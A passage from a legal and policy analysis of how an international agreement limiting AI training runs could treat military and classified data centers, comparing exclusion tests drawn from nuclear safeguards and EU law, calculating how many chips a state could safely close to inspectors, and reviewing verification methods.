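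F might be small as well, because the contractor defenses in US law mostly protect companies that do what the government authorizes. Suppose in the invented case C is zero and the penalty is $100 million instead of $1 billion. The expected benefit is still $400 million, so the developer would gain from the false label even if it were certain to be caught.

The cost argument is strongest against a developer that would itself have to pay for real classified status. It is weakest when the government wants the site closed to inspectors, the case that should worry other countries most.

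### How Fable 5 became a security matter in three days

The treatment of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how fast the US government can act against a commercial model it has neither classified nor bought. On June 2 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which set up a voluntary system for testing new models. Agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order specified that this part did not authorize a mandatory licensing system.

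Anthropic launched Fable 5 a week later. It had the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, a model for selected users, but more safeguards. On June 12, three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned off both models for everyone.

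The government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. Outsiders had trouble judging who was right because the government did not publish its letter, which Anthropic said contained no details of the security concern. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department often sends such letters privately to tell an exporter that it needs a license. They usually concern particular buyers, such as Chinese chip companies, but this one covered every foreigner in the world.

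The legal basis was also new. The letter cited a power to control emerging technologies and a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. As Mayer Brown notes, the department had held that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to let it regulate remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

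The restrictions ended before any court settled the question. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 he withdrew the license requirement for both models. Bove reports that Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before release and to assign research teams to the government's concerns. Another developer had announced on June 26 that it was limiting its newest models to a small group of partners at the government's request. The government thus gained considerable influence over the release of commercial models in under a month, although the June 2 order had described the arrangement as voluntary.

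This was not the kind of strategic designation that could shield a data center. The government restricted who could use the models, did not close any building, and acted against Anthropic's wishes. The measure also did the company serious harm, whereas a label that kept out only inspectors might do it none. Anthropic was not a favored defense contractor either, since the Pentagon was removing its products at the time.

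That last fact makes the episode more relevant to inspections, because it shows that a government can treat a commercial model as a security matter without a defense contract. The government doesn't have to satisfy the ownership rule for classified information either, since export controls apply to privately owned technology. These controls could also restrict inspectors. Under the Commerce Department's regulations, letting a foreigner look at an item can count as an export if it reveals controlled technology. An inspector from another country might therefore need a license to review a developer's training code, and the department could decline to issue one. Export controls would be harder to use against chip counting, because seeing the racks reveals much less about how to build a model.

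The classified tests in the June 2 order could also create official secrets about models that a developer trained entirely for commercial use. The government would produce the test results, so they would meet the ownership rule. If the developer kept a copy at its training site, officials could truthfully say that the site held classified information. A locked cabinet would be enough to protect the copy, but a government that wanted to keep inspectors out of the whole building could cite it as a reason.

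## Which tests could decide what qualifies for an exclusion?

The drawbacks of making a false security claim won't be enough to deter states, so an agreement would have to limit what they may close to inspectors. Negotiators could borrow five tests from existing law: who owns the site, who pays for the work, whether the information is formally classified, whether the purpose is exclusively military, and whether the sensitive part can be separated from the rest.

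Four invented cases help to compare them:

- A developer turns 2,000 of the 100,000 chips on its campus into a classified enclave, and trains a model there on secret data for the defense ministry.
- A developer trains a model on a commercial cluster, and the ministry later runs a copy on its classified network.
- A cloud company leases a 100,000-chip cluster to the ministry for ten days a month and to a frontier developer for the rest.
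- A developer trains commercial models on a campus beside a military base.

The enclave has the best claim to protection. The leased cluster holds secrets for part of each month. The cluster whose model the ministry copied has almost no claim, because the secrets arise on the ministry's network. The campus beside the base contains nothing secret, although inspectors might see something on the way in. A good test would protect the enclave and the ministry's data on the leased cluster, and leave everything else open to inspection.

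### Owners and payers

Under an ownership test, a state could exclude only sites that belong to its armed forces or security agencies. US nuclear law similarly bars inspectors from certain Defense and Energy Department sites. The test's main advantage is that outsiders could check ownership from land records without learning any secrets.

Frontier developers' own buildings would also clearly not qualify. *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2008) concerned the helicopter maker Agusta, which the Italian state partly owned. The European Court of Justice held that even a minority private shareholding prevents a state from controlling a company as it controls its own departments. By that standard, a developer's data centers would not become state sites if a government bought a stake in the company.

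An ownership test would wrongly reject the enclave, since the developer owns the building, and wrongly admit commercial data centers on military land, like those planned for Fort Bliss and Dugway. A government could also buy a developer's building and lease it back.

A payment test would instead let a state exclude work that its defense budget funds. The nearest model is the US nuclear rules, which cover every defense program that the Pentagon pays for. This test would protect the enclave, but a ministry could also use it to shield a commercial training run from inspection by paying for a small part of the run. Requiring the ministry to pay at least half would prevent the crudest form of this abuse, though a company and a ministry that both wanted to keep inspectors out could probably arrange their contracts to meet any threshold. The test would also wrongly deny an exclusion to secret work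 that a developer funds itself in the hope of a later contract.

Military funding can also benefit commercial products. Italy gave state support to two AgustaWestland projects, a helicopter and a tilt-rotor aircraft. The European Commission (2009) accepted that the projects were military and closed a six-year investigation, but found that they also affected the civilian market. The European Commission (2011) then announced that the company had to repay part of the support because the civilian versions had benefited. HeliHub (2011) reported the amount as €25 million.

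The Commission could act on the civilian benefits without disputing that the projects were military. An AI agreement could similarly count a training run against the limit even if a ministry had paid for it. The comparison is imperfect because a company can't undo a training run the way it can repay a subsidy.

### Classified information

A classification test would let a state exclude places that hold formally classified information, under rules like those in Executive Order 13526, the US order on classification. The enclave would clearly qualify. But the same state that seeks the exclusion would decide what is classified, and a single classified document could be enough to close a building to inspectors. The test would also wrongly deny protection to sensitive unclassified information, such as the military data in the Pentagon's IL4 and IL5 cloud systems.

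States also classify different things. China's state secrets law covers economic development as well as science and technology, so the same exclusion for classified work could shield many more data centers from inspection in China than in the United States.

A British customs case suggests a more modest role for official labels. European rules gave importers of military equipment a special certificate, partly to keep details of the equipment confidential. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 1COR, the certificate was a declaration by or for the importer that officials could check later, and it did not determine how they should categorize the goods. In an AI agreement, a secrecy stamp could similarly entitle a state to ask for protection without determining how much it gets.

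### Exclusively military purposes

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has a test based on purpose. Under Article 2(3), in the text published by the Council of the EU (2024), the act does not apply to AI systems "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a public body or a private company does the work. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) amended the act in July 2026, but the amended text reproduced in *Article 2 Scope* has the same military exemption.

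Recital 24, part of the act's explanatory preamble, covers mixed uses. If a company offers a system for both military and civilian purposes, it must comply with the act. If someone uses a military system for a civilian purpose, even temporarily, the act applies to that use. If an army adopts a civilian system, the army's use is exempt. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* gives the example of a company that sells a system for identifying people at a distance to both police forces and national security agencies. The company must comply with the act, but the act doesn't cover an intelligence agency's use of the system for national security.

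The exemption therefore depends on how something is used and doesn't extend to everything connected with that use. If an AI agreement worked the same way, a ministry that ran a commercial model on its classified network would not close the cluster that trained the model to inspectors. Leasing a cluster to the ministry for ten days a month would not make the cluster exclusively military either. Such a rule would exclude most of the claims based on "association" that the US nuclear exclusion allows.

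The enclave is exclusively military, but the campus as a whole is not, so the agreement would have to specify that the test applies to the smallest area the operator can separate. Otherwise, a strict inspector could reject a genuine claim, or a government could describe the whole campus as a military project.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because a model's purpose usually becomes clear when someone sells it or puts it to use. The AI Act largely does not cover the earlier stages, since Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market. Inspectors enforcing a limit on training need to know the purpose before the run starts, when they have only the government's statement of its intentions. A developer could train a model in a hall that its government had declared military and begin selling the model a year later. The AI Act's rules would then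 apply to the product, but letting inspectors in at that point would not undo a banned run.

"National security" is also a vaguer purpose than "military". According to the law blog Verfassungsblog, the exemption conflicts with earlier EU case law, and national security is hard to distinguish from public security. The civil society group ECNL (2022) pointed out that an earlier draft left unclear whether the act would cover systems that companies built on their own initiative to sell only to armed forces. The final wording seems to exempt them, so a developer might be able to claim an exclusively military purpose before it had any defense contract.

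The most serious problem with a test of exclusively military purpose is that a dangerous project could pass it honestly. If a government secretly trained a model far above the agreed limit to plan military operations, the model would qualify because its purpose would be exclusively military. This is acceptable in the AI Act, which mainly regulates civilian products and leaves warfare to other law. But an AI agreement that limited military as well as commercial training might require a military purpose for an exclusion, and could not treat that purpose as sufficient.

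### When is a product "specifically military"?

An older European rule depends on both the product and the buyer's intended use. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take the measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in connection with making or trading arms. The measures must not harm competition in products that are "not intended for specifically military purposes", and judges have taken this limit seriously, even though "it considers necessary" sounds self-judging.

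Heuninckx (2014), in slides for a conference on defense procurement, gives other conditions. The product must be on a list of military goods that the member states adopted in 1958, and any less restrictive measure must be insufficient to protect the security interest. But the state doesn't have to notify anyone in advance.

The helicopter judgment shows how the rule works. For years Italy bought Agusta helicopters for its police, coast guard, fire brigades, forestry corps and other services without competitive bidding. It argued that the security exception covered helicopters for its military corps because they could serve both military and civilian purposes. The court rejected this argument. According to its press release, *Italy is declared to be in breach of its Treaty obligations* (2008), Italy had admitted that the helicopters were certainly for civilian use and only possibly for military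 use.

The court also required Italy to prove that the exception applied. Italy said competitive bidding would expose sensitive information about how Agusta made the helicopters, but it could not show that a confidentiality requirement would fail to protect that information. A government that wanted to keep inspectors out of a data center might similarly have to explain why covering screens or restricting what inspectors took away wouldn't be enough.

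A Finnish case went further, because there the buyer did intend a military use. The European Court of Justice's *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy* (2012) concerned a tiltable turntable for electromagnetic measurements. The technical research center of the Finnish Defence Forces had bought it for use in simulated combat, but it had a largely similar civilian use. As Teare, Nelson and Campos (2012) explain, the court held that the buyer's military purpose was not enough for the exception to apply. The equipment itself had to be specially designed or substantially modified for military use, and an essential security interest had to be at stake.

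For AI, this rule would often protect the model but not the chips. A developer that retrains a model on classified data has arguably modified it substantially for military use, so the government could exclude that model. But the chips are the same ones that commercial customers rent, so the government couldn't exclude them just because the ministry was using them. That seems close to the right result for the enclave, if inspectors can check the chips without seeing the model.

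The test would still wrongly deny protection to ordinary servers full of secret documents and wrongly grant it to a huge data center with chips designed for the military. *Defence Procurement*, a 2012 commentary on the case law, notes that a specifically military purpose is hard to establish for products with mixed uses. A general-purpose AI model has a wider mix of uses than most products.

Article 346 also says that no member state has to supply information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. A government facing inspectors might prefer to use this part, which does not mention specifically military products. Negotiators who copied the article for its narrow rule on goods could therefore accidentally bring in a much broader rule on secrets.

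### Paragraph 14 and the submarines

Under a separability test, a state could close to inspectors only the part it can't protect in any other way. India did something like this when it offered to move a French-supplied reactor core out of its Mumbai research center. The most developed legal model is paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, the standard safeguards agreement for states without nuclear weapons. It deals with amounts of nuclear material instead of buildings.

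These states may still use nuclear material for some military purposes, such as fueling a submarine. Paragraph 14 sets out what a state must do before it takes material out of safeguards for such a use:

1. It tells the IAEA about the activity, and confirms that the material is not under a separate pledge of peaceful use and will not go into nuclear weapons.
2. It agrees with the IAEA on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, the period or circumstances in which safeguards will not apply.
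3. It keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the unsafeguarded material in the country.
4. It puts the material back under safeguards as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA must agree to the arrangement, but only to matters such as timing, procedure and reporting. It does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it, but the state must disclose how much material is involved. The ban on nuclear weapons still applies to material outside safeguards, whereas the AI Act does not apply at all to a system that qualifies for its exemption.

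Critics have long called paragraph 14 a loophole. A state could withdraw weapons-grade uranium from inspection, say it was for submarines and build bombs with it. The exclusion can also last for decades, since the fuel in some submarine reactors lasts more than 30 years. But a state that wanted to keep a program's existence secret would find the rule unacceptable.

No country had used paragraph 14 when Australia began formal talks on it with the IAEA in 2023. Australia plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines with American and British help. It has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and it will receive the reactors as sealed, welded units from which the fuel would be very hard to remove. China has objected, arguing that all IAEA members should have a say in the arrangement.

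Brazil, which is building its own submarine and enriches its own uranium, opened talks in 2022. Its safeguards agreement, which it shares with Argentina, has a somewhat different clause that provides for "special procedures" while the fuel is in use. Both negotiations were still going on in 2025, so they had not settled how much the IAEA will be able to verify once fuel is inside a submarine. The drafters of an AI agreement would most want to copy that part.

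### How many chips could a state safely close?

A version of paragraph 14 for AI would let a government exempt a stated amount of computing power in a named enclave from inspection between two dates. The training limit would still apply there. The government would not have to describe the military work, but other countries could calculate the worst the enclave could do.

Suppose that each chip can do s operations per second, that training uses a fraction u of this on average, and that the agreement bans runs above L operations. An enclave with N chips cannot reach the limit in T seconds if

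N < L / (s × u × T)

With the same figures as for the hypothetical campus (10^15 operations per second per chip and 40% use) and a limit of 10^26 operations, a state could close about 7,900 chips to inspection for a year without being able to complete a banned run on them. The 2,000-chip enclave is well below that number. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations, the number falls to about 79 chips.

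Chips are harder to account for than uranium in some ways. An operator can replace them with faster ones, so the government would have to declare total computing power, not just the number of chips. Small enclaves could also be linked, and twenty of them with 2,000 chips each could reach 10^26 operations in about ten weeks. Paragraph 14 points to a solution because it requires the state to report the total quantity of unsafeguarded material in the country. An AI agreement could cap the equivalent total for computing power.

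It would also need to define what makes an enclave separate. The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, to stop developers from splitting a large cluster into small ones that escape monitoring. Under this definition, the enclave and the rest of the campus would be a single cluster because they are in the same place, and inspectors would monitor both. The US nuclear exclusion treats location in the opposite way, since it can exempt a site from inspection because it is near something sensitive. An agreement that permitted enclaves could drop the location rule but keep the one about fast links.

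A separability test would fail where a developer had mixed military and commercial work too thoroughly to separate them. For example, a developer might use a model trained on classified data as the starting point for its next commercial model. Applying the test strictly in such cases would expose real secrets to inspectors, but exempting mixed work from inspection would give developers a reason to mix the two on purpose. It would probably be better to require the developer to separate them within a fixed period, and to restrict what inspectors could see until then.

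### The four cases compared

In the table, "closed" means the state could keep inspectors out, and "open" means inspectors could enter, under managed access if necessary. Purpose has two rows because the AI Act and the Article 346 cases treat it differently.

| Test | Enclave training on classified data | Commercial cluster, model later copied to a classified network | Cluster leased part-time to the ministry | Commercial campus beside a base |
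|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the site | Open | Open | Open | Open, unless the land is military |
| Who pays | Closed | Open, unless the ministry helped pay for training | Closed during the lease | Open |
| Classified information | Closed | Open, unless there are classified files on site | Closed while secret data is there | Open |
| Exclusively military use (AI Act) | Closed | Open | Open | Open |
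| Specially made for the military (Article 346 cases) | Model closed, chips open | Open | Chips open | Open |
| Separable part (paragraph 14) | Closed, up to a size limit | Open | Ministry's data closed, chips open | Open |

None of the tests would exempt the ordinary commercial cluster from inspection merely because the ministry later copied its model, or the campus merely because it is beside a base. A government would need broader rules, such as those on proximity and association in the US nuclear exclusion, to keep inspectors out of either. Almost any of these tests would therefore keep the sites that matter most to an AI agreement open to inspection, as long as someone other than the government concerned could check the facts.

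The leased cluster is the hardest case. It could do about 3.5×10^25 operations in each ten-day lease, so the ministry could pass 10^26 in three leases by saving the partly trained model and continuing the next month. If the payment or classification test closed the cluster to inspectors during each lease, inspectors who visited between leases might see nothing wrong. The AI Act's test avoids this if it applies to the cluster as a whole. But the exemption covers systems "in so far" as their use is exclusively military, and a government could argue that the cluster becomes military for ten days at a time. The safest rule would let the ministry remove or encrypt its data but would still count every operation on the chips, whoever had leased them.

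### Conditions on a valid claim

Even a good test would need conditions on how governments use it. For example, a state would have to designate an area before anyone asked to inspect it, which would rule out late labels like Iraq's. New military work will sometimes begin after the agreement does, so states would need a way to add areas. Inspectors could count the chips in a new area before it closed, which would also discourage governments from declaring areas much larger than they needed.

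Each designation should also name a senior official who has personally reviewed it. American courts already require something similar for state secrets claims, whereas the manager of the military project can start a request under the US nuclear rules. Senior review doesn't guarantee honesty, however, since Hegseth, a cabinet member, ordered the supply chain label on Anthropic that a judge found to be an apparent pretext.

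An expiry date would stop exclusions from outlasting the contracts behind them, but it would achieve little if renewal were automatic, as the yearly exemptions for the base at Groom Lake suggest. Renewal also creates a problem specific to computing. The 2,000-chip enclave stays well below 10^26 operations in any single year, but it would pass that limit after four years if the government kept renewing the exclusion and continued the same training run. The count of possible operations would have to carry over into each new period until inspectors had confirmed that no such run existed.

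The excluded area should also be the smallest that the operator can separate, and the government should have to show that lighter protection would not work. Article 346 already applies this test to trade by barring measures more restrictive than necessary. For the campus beside a base, a fixed route and an escort would be enough. For the enclave, the government might have to build a wall and cut the fast network links before it could claim any exclusion. That way, the government would pay for the separation and inspectors would keep access to the rest of the campus.

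### Would powerful states accept any of this?

If powerful states refuse every test that constrains them, the choice between tests hardly matters. Considerable evidence supports this worry. The United States reserved an unlimited right to exclude sites from its nuclear inspections, and India insisted on drawing up its own list. Scher and colleagues accept that the major powers would join an AI agreement only if it suited their security and economic interests. Even EU governments, which have given up far more sovereignty than the United States or China would, kept their national security powers outside the AI Act.

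The best evidence on the other side is that the United States and China both joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no national security exclusion. Congress later gave the president the power to refuse inspections, which weakens the example, but both countries accepted a strict text when they wanted the same limits to apply to others.

Outside incentives would help with some countries. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that only states with certified regulation should be able to import advanced chips. A state that needed those chips might well accept a narrow exclusion to get them. The incentive would have much less effect on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips, or on China, which is trying to make its own.

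Any limits the United States and China accept would probably have to be in the text from the beginning, because the two countries are unlikely to accept a court that could tighten loose wording later. Judges did this with Article 346, but EU members had already accepted a court with power over them.

The objection has more force against a purpose test than against a limit on computing power. Under a purpose test, outsiders must judge whether a secret project is truly military, which defense ministries would dislike. Under a limit, they need to know only how much computing power is closed to inspection. Negotiators could go further and give each country a fixed allowance, for example 5,000 chips, that it may close without giving a reason. If runs above 10^26 operations were banned, inspectors would then have to rule one out only about every 19 months. A government could still waste part of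 its allowance on a false claim, but it would have less left for its real secrets.

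## Can training be checked without opening the classified work?

A government has a weaker case for excluding a data center from inspection if inspectors can check the training there without learning any secrets. States could make that easier by keeping AI data centers physically separate from sensitive military work. This needs no new technology, but it gets harder with every new site that combines the two. States could also check the computations using methods that keep their content hidden. In principle, this would work even inside a classified enclave, but the researchers who propose it expect some of the main parts to take years to develop.

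### Keeping military work somewhere else

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from MIRI, rates separation from sensitive military facilities as highly feasible within one to two years. It also recommends keeping AI chips apart from ordinary computing. If a building holds both, inspectors can't tell from its power use how much AI work it is doing, and restricting the AI chips may disrupt unrelated work.

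*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, gives a reason for the same advice. An inspector who walks past a rack of AI chips learns almost nothing of military value, but may learn a great deal from seeing an advanced weapon or the machines that make it. States that house the two together may later have to forgo inspections or move equipment in a hurry. The report therefore recommends that governments adopt the rule now, before any treaty exists. The US Army's plans for commercial data centers at Fort Bliss and Dugway conflict with this advice.

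Where a site already mixes classified and other work, the obvious remedy is to move one part out. On the hypothetical campus of 100,000 chips, moving the 2,000 in the classified enclave would be far cheaper than moving the other 98,000. An agreement could also start by letting each state exempt a small number of sites or workloads, as Harack and colleagues suggest, and tighten the limit over time. That would give governments time to make such moves, but temporary exemptions can become routine, as the yearly ones at Groom Lake did. The number and size of the exemptions would also roughly show other countries how much computing a state devotes to military AI, which some governments would dislike.

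Separating military from commercial work makes it harder to exclude a commercial data center from inspection, but a ministry could still train a model above the agreed limit at a purely military site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* anticipates political resistance to physical inspections of data centers that run classified networks, and prefers to track AI chips from the factory onward. Other countries might then know how many chips had gone to a military site, but not what they were used for.

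### Checking a computation without seeing it

Harack and colleagues make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret projects, and they think a future treaty may need detailed rules even for those. Their methods therefore have to work when the operator refuses to show anyone its data.

They aim for a system in which outsiders learn nothing about a computation, but its owner can later prove exactly what ran and that nothing else did. No existing system achieves this. Their approximation would work roughly as follows for a ministry that trains a model in a classified enclave:

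1. Engineers from both states inspect the enclave's hardware. Cameras and other sensors then show whether anyone tampers with it.
2. During training, equipment in the enclave calculates cryptographic commitments to the training record, which includes the data, the code and successive versions of the model. A commitment is a short string derived from a file. It doesn't reveal the file, but if the ministry later substitutes a different one, the string won't match.
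3. The other state receives the commitments and nothing else.
4. The ministry later submits the record to a neutral data center, which both states monitor and which might stand in a third country. Computers there check that the record matches the commitments and obeys the rules.
5. Both states learn the result, and the neutral data center erases the record.

The AI chips could produce the commitments. Some leading chips already have "confidential computing" features, which protect data during a computation and let an outsider confirm what code is running. Network equipment could instead calculate commitments to the data that passes between machines. This avoids having to trust the chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully after manufacture, but it needs more research.

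The neutral data center would not have to repeat the whole training run, which would cost as much as the original. It could rerun parts chosen at random after the ministry had committed to all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, give the arithmetic. If a fraction f of the records is false, k random checks will find at least one false record with probability

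1 − (1 − f)^k

For example, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, however many records there are.

A limit on the size of training runs should need far fewer checks, because a banned run is hard to fit into a small share of the records. The enclave's 2,000 chips can do about 6×10^24 operations in 90 days, so a run above the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 would use at least 16% of that capacity. Suppose the ministry disguised the run as permitted work, and each record covered the same amount of computing. At least 16% of the records would be false, and 19 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding a false one.

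Rerunning a computation to check a training record works only if the rerun reliably exposes a false record. Large AI computations often don't repeat exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. An inspector must therefore allow for small discrepancies, which a cheat can try to exploit. This problem has become easier to solve. Cankaya and colleagues report that in 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that makes such computations repeatable in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

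A defense ministry might object more strongly to the neutral data center, because it would have to send its classified training data to a building it did not fully control. Harack and colleagues concede that such a facility has security problems with no publicly known robust solution. Each side might insist on being able to erase everything there without the other's consent.

A rival could also use the tests to spy. It could submit one that checked whether a model recognized a particular camouflage pattern, and learn about a military weakness from the result. The ministry could read the test software first and refuse anything suspicious, though part of a test may have to stay secret so that the ministry can't train its model to pass. Checking compliance with a limit on computing power largely avoids this problem, because it doesn't require examining what the model can do.

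If software couldn't settle a question, human assessors could study the record and report only yes or no. But nobody can erase their memories afterward, so in the most sensitive cases they might have to live and work in isolated places for years. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most situations.

### Could a military hide even the location of its computers?

Harack and colleagues list the even more ambitious goal of letting militaries show they are following the rules while the other side learns "nothing else about their activities", not even where their computers are.

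One proposal is to build small data centers inside shipping containers. Both states would inspect a container's chips at a joint facility and seal it. The military would then move the container to a secret place, where it would keep transmitting evidence that the chips were being used within the rules and that nobody had opened it. If the transmissions stopped, the agreement could require the military to bring the container back for inspection.

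The other side would still know how many chips it had inspected. It might also learn the container's location if the sensors picked up a loud noise or a small earthquake, because the exact timing could show where the container was. Broken chips would be a nuisance too, because replacing them would require another joint inspection. Harack and colleagues call the idea highly speculative and doubt whether militaries would accept such detailed monitoring of their equipment.

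The goal also appears in their discussion of rules for inference, not training. In one arrangement they describe, the containers would run only finished models, and all major training would stay in large data centers at known locations. A state that left the agreement would then risk attack on its training sites but keep many of its hidden computers, so its rivals would have less to gain from striking first. This arrangement therefore gives a government little reason to keep a training site's location secret.

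### Several checks instead of one

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* relies more on redundancy. It sets out six layers of verification, each of which could confirm compliance alone if states fully developed it. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies.

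States could probably get around the technical layers until researchers improve them substantially. The layers that depend on people are closer to ready because they need little new technology, but secrecy weakens them the most. Harack and colleagues assume that whistleblower programs can help in fairly open settings, such as academic research, but not with militaries or secret government projects. A government can choose loyal staff for a secret project, keep everyone else away from it, and threaten anyone who might talk.

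Several imperfect checks can work well together. If a cheat has a 20% chance of getting past one check and a 5% chance of getting past another, the chance of getting past both is 1%, provided the checks are independent. In a classified enclave, the same ministry controls the building, the equipment and the staff, so whatever helps it defeat one check may well help it defeat the next.

### What exists, and what would take years?

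The table compares the main pieces. The times come mostly from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and are rough guesses about how long a serious effort would take.

| Piece | What it would establish | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips, and cameras | How many chips are present, and whether anyone moves them | Usable now, if the state grants access |
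| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Whether insiders report a violation | Under a year |
| Secure processors added to existing chips | Whether the chips did the declared work | 1–3 years |
| New AI chips with stronger security | The same, from inside the chip | 2–5 years, including the time to replace older chips |
| Neutral data center | Whether the training record is genuine and follows the rules | Possibly years of joint work |
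| Sealed containers | Whether chips at a secret location follow the rules | Highly speculative |

Harack and colleagues estimate that a crash program could get the whole system covering a few important data centers in about a year. More robust systems covering more chips would take one to three years of intense effort. They judge that rules on data center computing could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious work.

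*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers how a developer might prove that a training run stayed under a limit without revealing the model or its data. It concludes that doing this on AI chips, to the standard regulators or a treaty would need, still requires research and development.

Cankaya and colleagues have designed one component in detail, a device that would sit on the cables between a data center and the outside world and calculate commitments to all the data that enters or leaves. Neither state would have to trust the other's processors, because each could watch the device through optical fibers that split the signal. The researchers' software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other groups have built equipment that filters traffic at the higher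 speed, so the gap can probably be closed. The researchers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but the complete design still needs testing in hardware.

Even if it worked perfectly, the device would only make it hard to get the results of undeclared work out of the building unnoticed. It would not rule out such work. The device would be useful at a commercial site, where a developer normally wants to sell access to its model. It would be much less useful at an enclave where a ministry both trained and used a model, because the model would never have to leave. Inspectors there would also need monitoring between the chips, which Cankaya and colleagues plan to cover in later work.

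For now, a government could truthfully say that no proven method lets foreign inspectors check classified training in detail without some risk to its secrets. But that doesn't justify stopping them from counting the chips, and the government's argument will weaken if the newer methods mature. Under a rule like Article 346, the government would then have to explain why those methods weren't good enough.

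### What can outsiders learn without going in?

If a government closes a site to inspectors anyway, other countries will have to rely on outside evidence. They will usually know where the site is, so they mainly need to find out how many chips it holds and what the chips are doing. Outside evidence can help them estimate the number, but it reveals very little about how the chips are used.

Satellites reliably detect data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Analysts recognize these buildings mainly by their cooling equipment. At a known site, the amount of cooling should also give a rough upper limit on the number of chips.

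Power use gives a similar estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the demand of 5,000 H100s at about 6 megawatts, or as much as 5,500 American homes use. At that rate, the hypothetical campus would need about 120 megawatts, and a separate building with 2,000 chips would need 2.4. Outsiders could easily tell the two apart. But if the enclave were inside the campus, they couldn't tell how many of the chips it contained, because the campus's total demand would be the same wherever the government drew the boundary.

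These estimates also go out of date as chips improve. Computing per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so after three years of upgrades a site could have about four times the computing power on the same electricity supply. Public grid records might also miss a data center on a military base if it had its own power plant, as some of the Army's planned sites may.

Total power consumption can show roughly how much computing took place, but it shows much less about what the chips were doing. Harack and colleagues point out that detailed measurements from inside a data center can't yet reliably distinguish training from other work, even when the operator isn't trying to disguise anything.

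Inspectors could use chip sales records to estimate the most AI chips that a state's closed sites could hold, by taking the state's total and subtracting the chips counted at every open site. Current records are not nearly good enough for this. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The other 4.5 million would fill 45 campuses like the hypothetical one. Epoch AI matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large ones. A treaty body with legal powers could do better, especially with new chips, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones.

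How much this helps depends on the agreement's training limit. Under a limit of 10^26 operations, a state could safely close about 7,900 chips to inspection for a year. Those chips would use about 9.5 megawatts, which is close to the size that satellites reliably detect, so outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing a separate closed site that was much too large. The 79 chips that would be safe under the MIRI draft's limit would use less than 100 kilowatts, and a site could hold many times that number without looking any different from outside.

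## Who could settle a dispute over a security designation?

If outside evidence suggests that a site closed to inspectors is far too large, and the government says the reason is secret, somebody would have to decide whether to believe the government. International tribunals have reviewed security claims several times, even under clauses that seem to leave the decision to the state. But those cases took years, and the United States has refused to accept rulings against it. An AI agreement would need a much faster procedure that still has some effect if the government ignores the outcome.

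### How far does a self-judging clause reach?

A treaty's wording can determine how closely a tribunal examines a security claim. A 1956 friendship treaty between the United States and Nicaragua did not rule out measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. It did not say "which it considers necessary", the usual wording of a self-judging clause. In the 1980s the United States had Nicaraguan ports mined and oil installations attacked, and Nicaragua sued. The International Court of Justice (1986), the UN's court for disputes between states, held that it had to decide for itself whether such measures were necessary, and found that they were not.

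A 1986 convention between France and Djibouti on criminal investigations lets either state refuse a request for help if it "considers" that helping would probably harm its security or other essential interests. In 2004 Djibouti asked for the French file on the death in Djibouti of Bernard Borrel, a French judge. A French investigating judge refused because the file contained material from the intelligence services.

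In *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), the International Court of Justice accepted that France had very wide discretion but held that it still had to act in good faith and for reasons the convention allowed. The separate *Declaration of Judge Keith* explained that good faith rules out using a power for an improper purpose. A strategic designation, made mainly to escape inspection, would fail this test by definition, but another state would have to prove that purpose.

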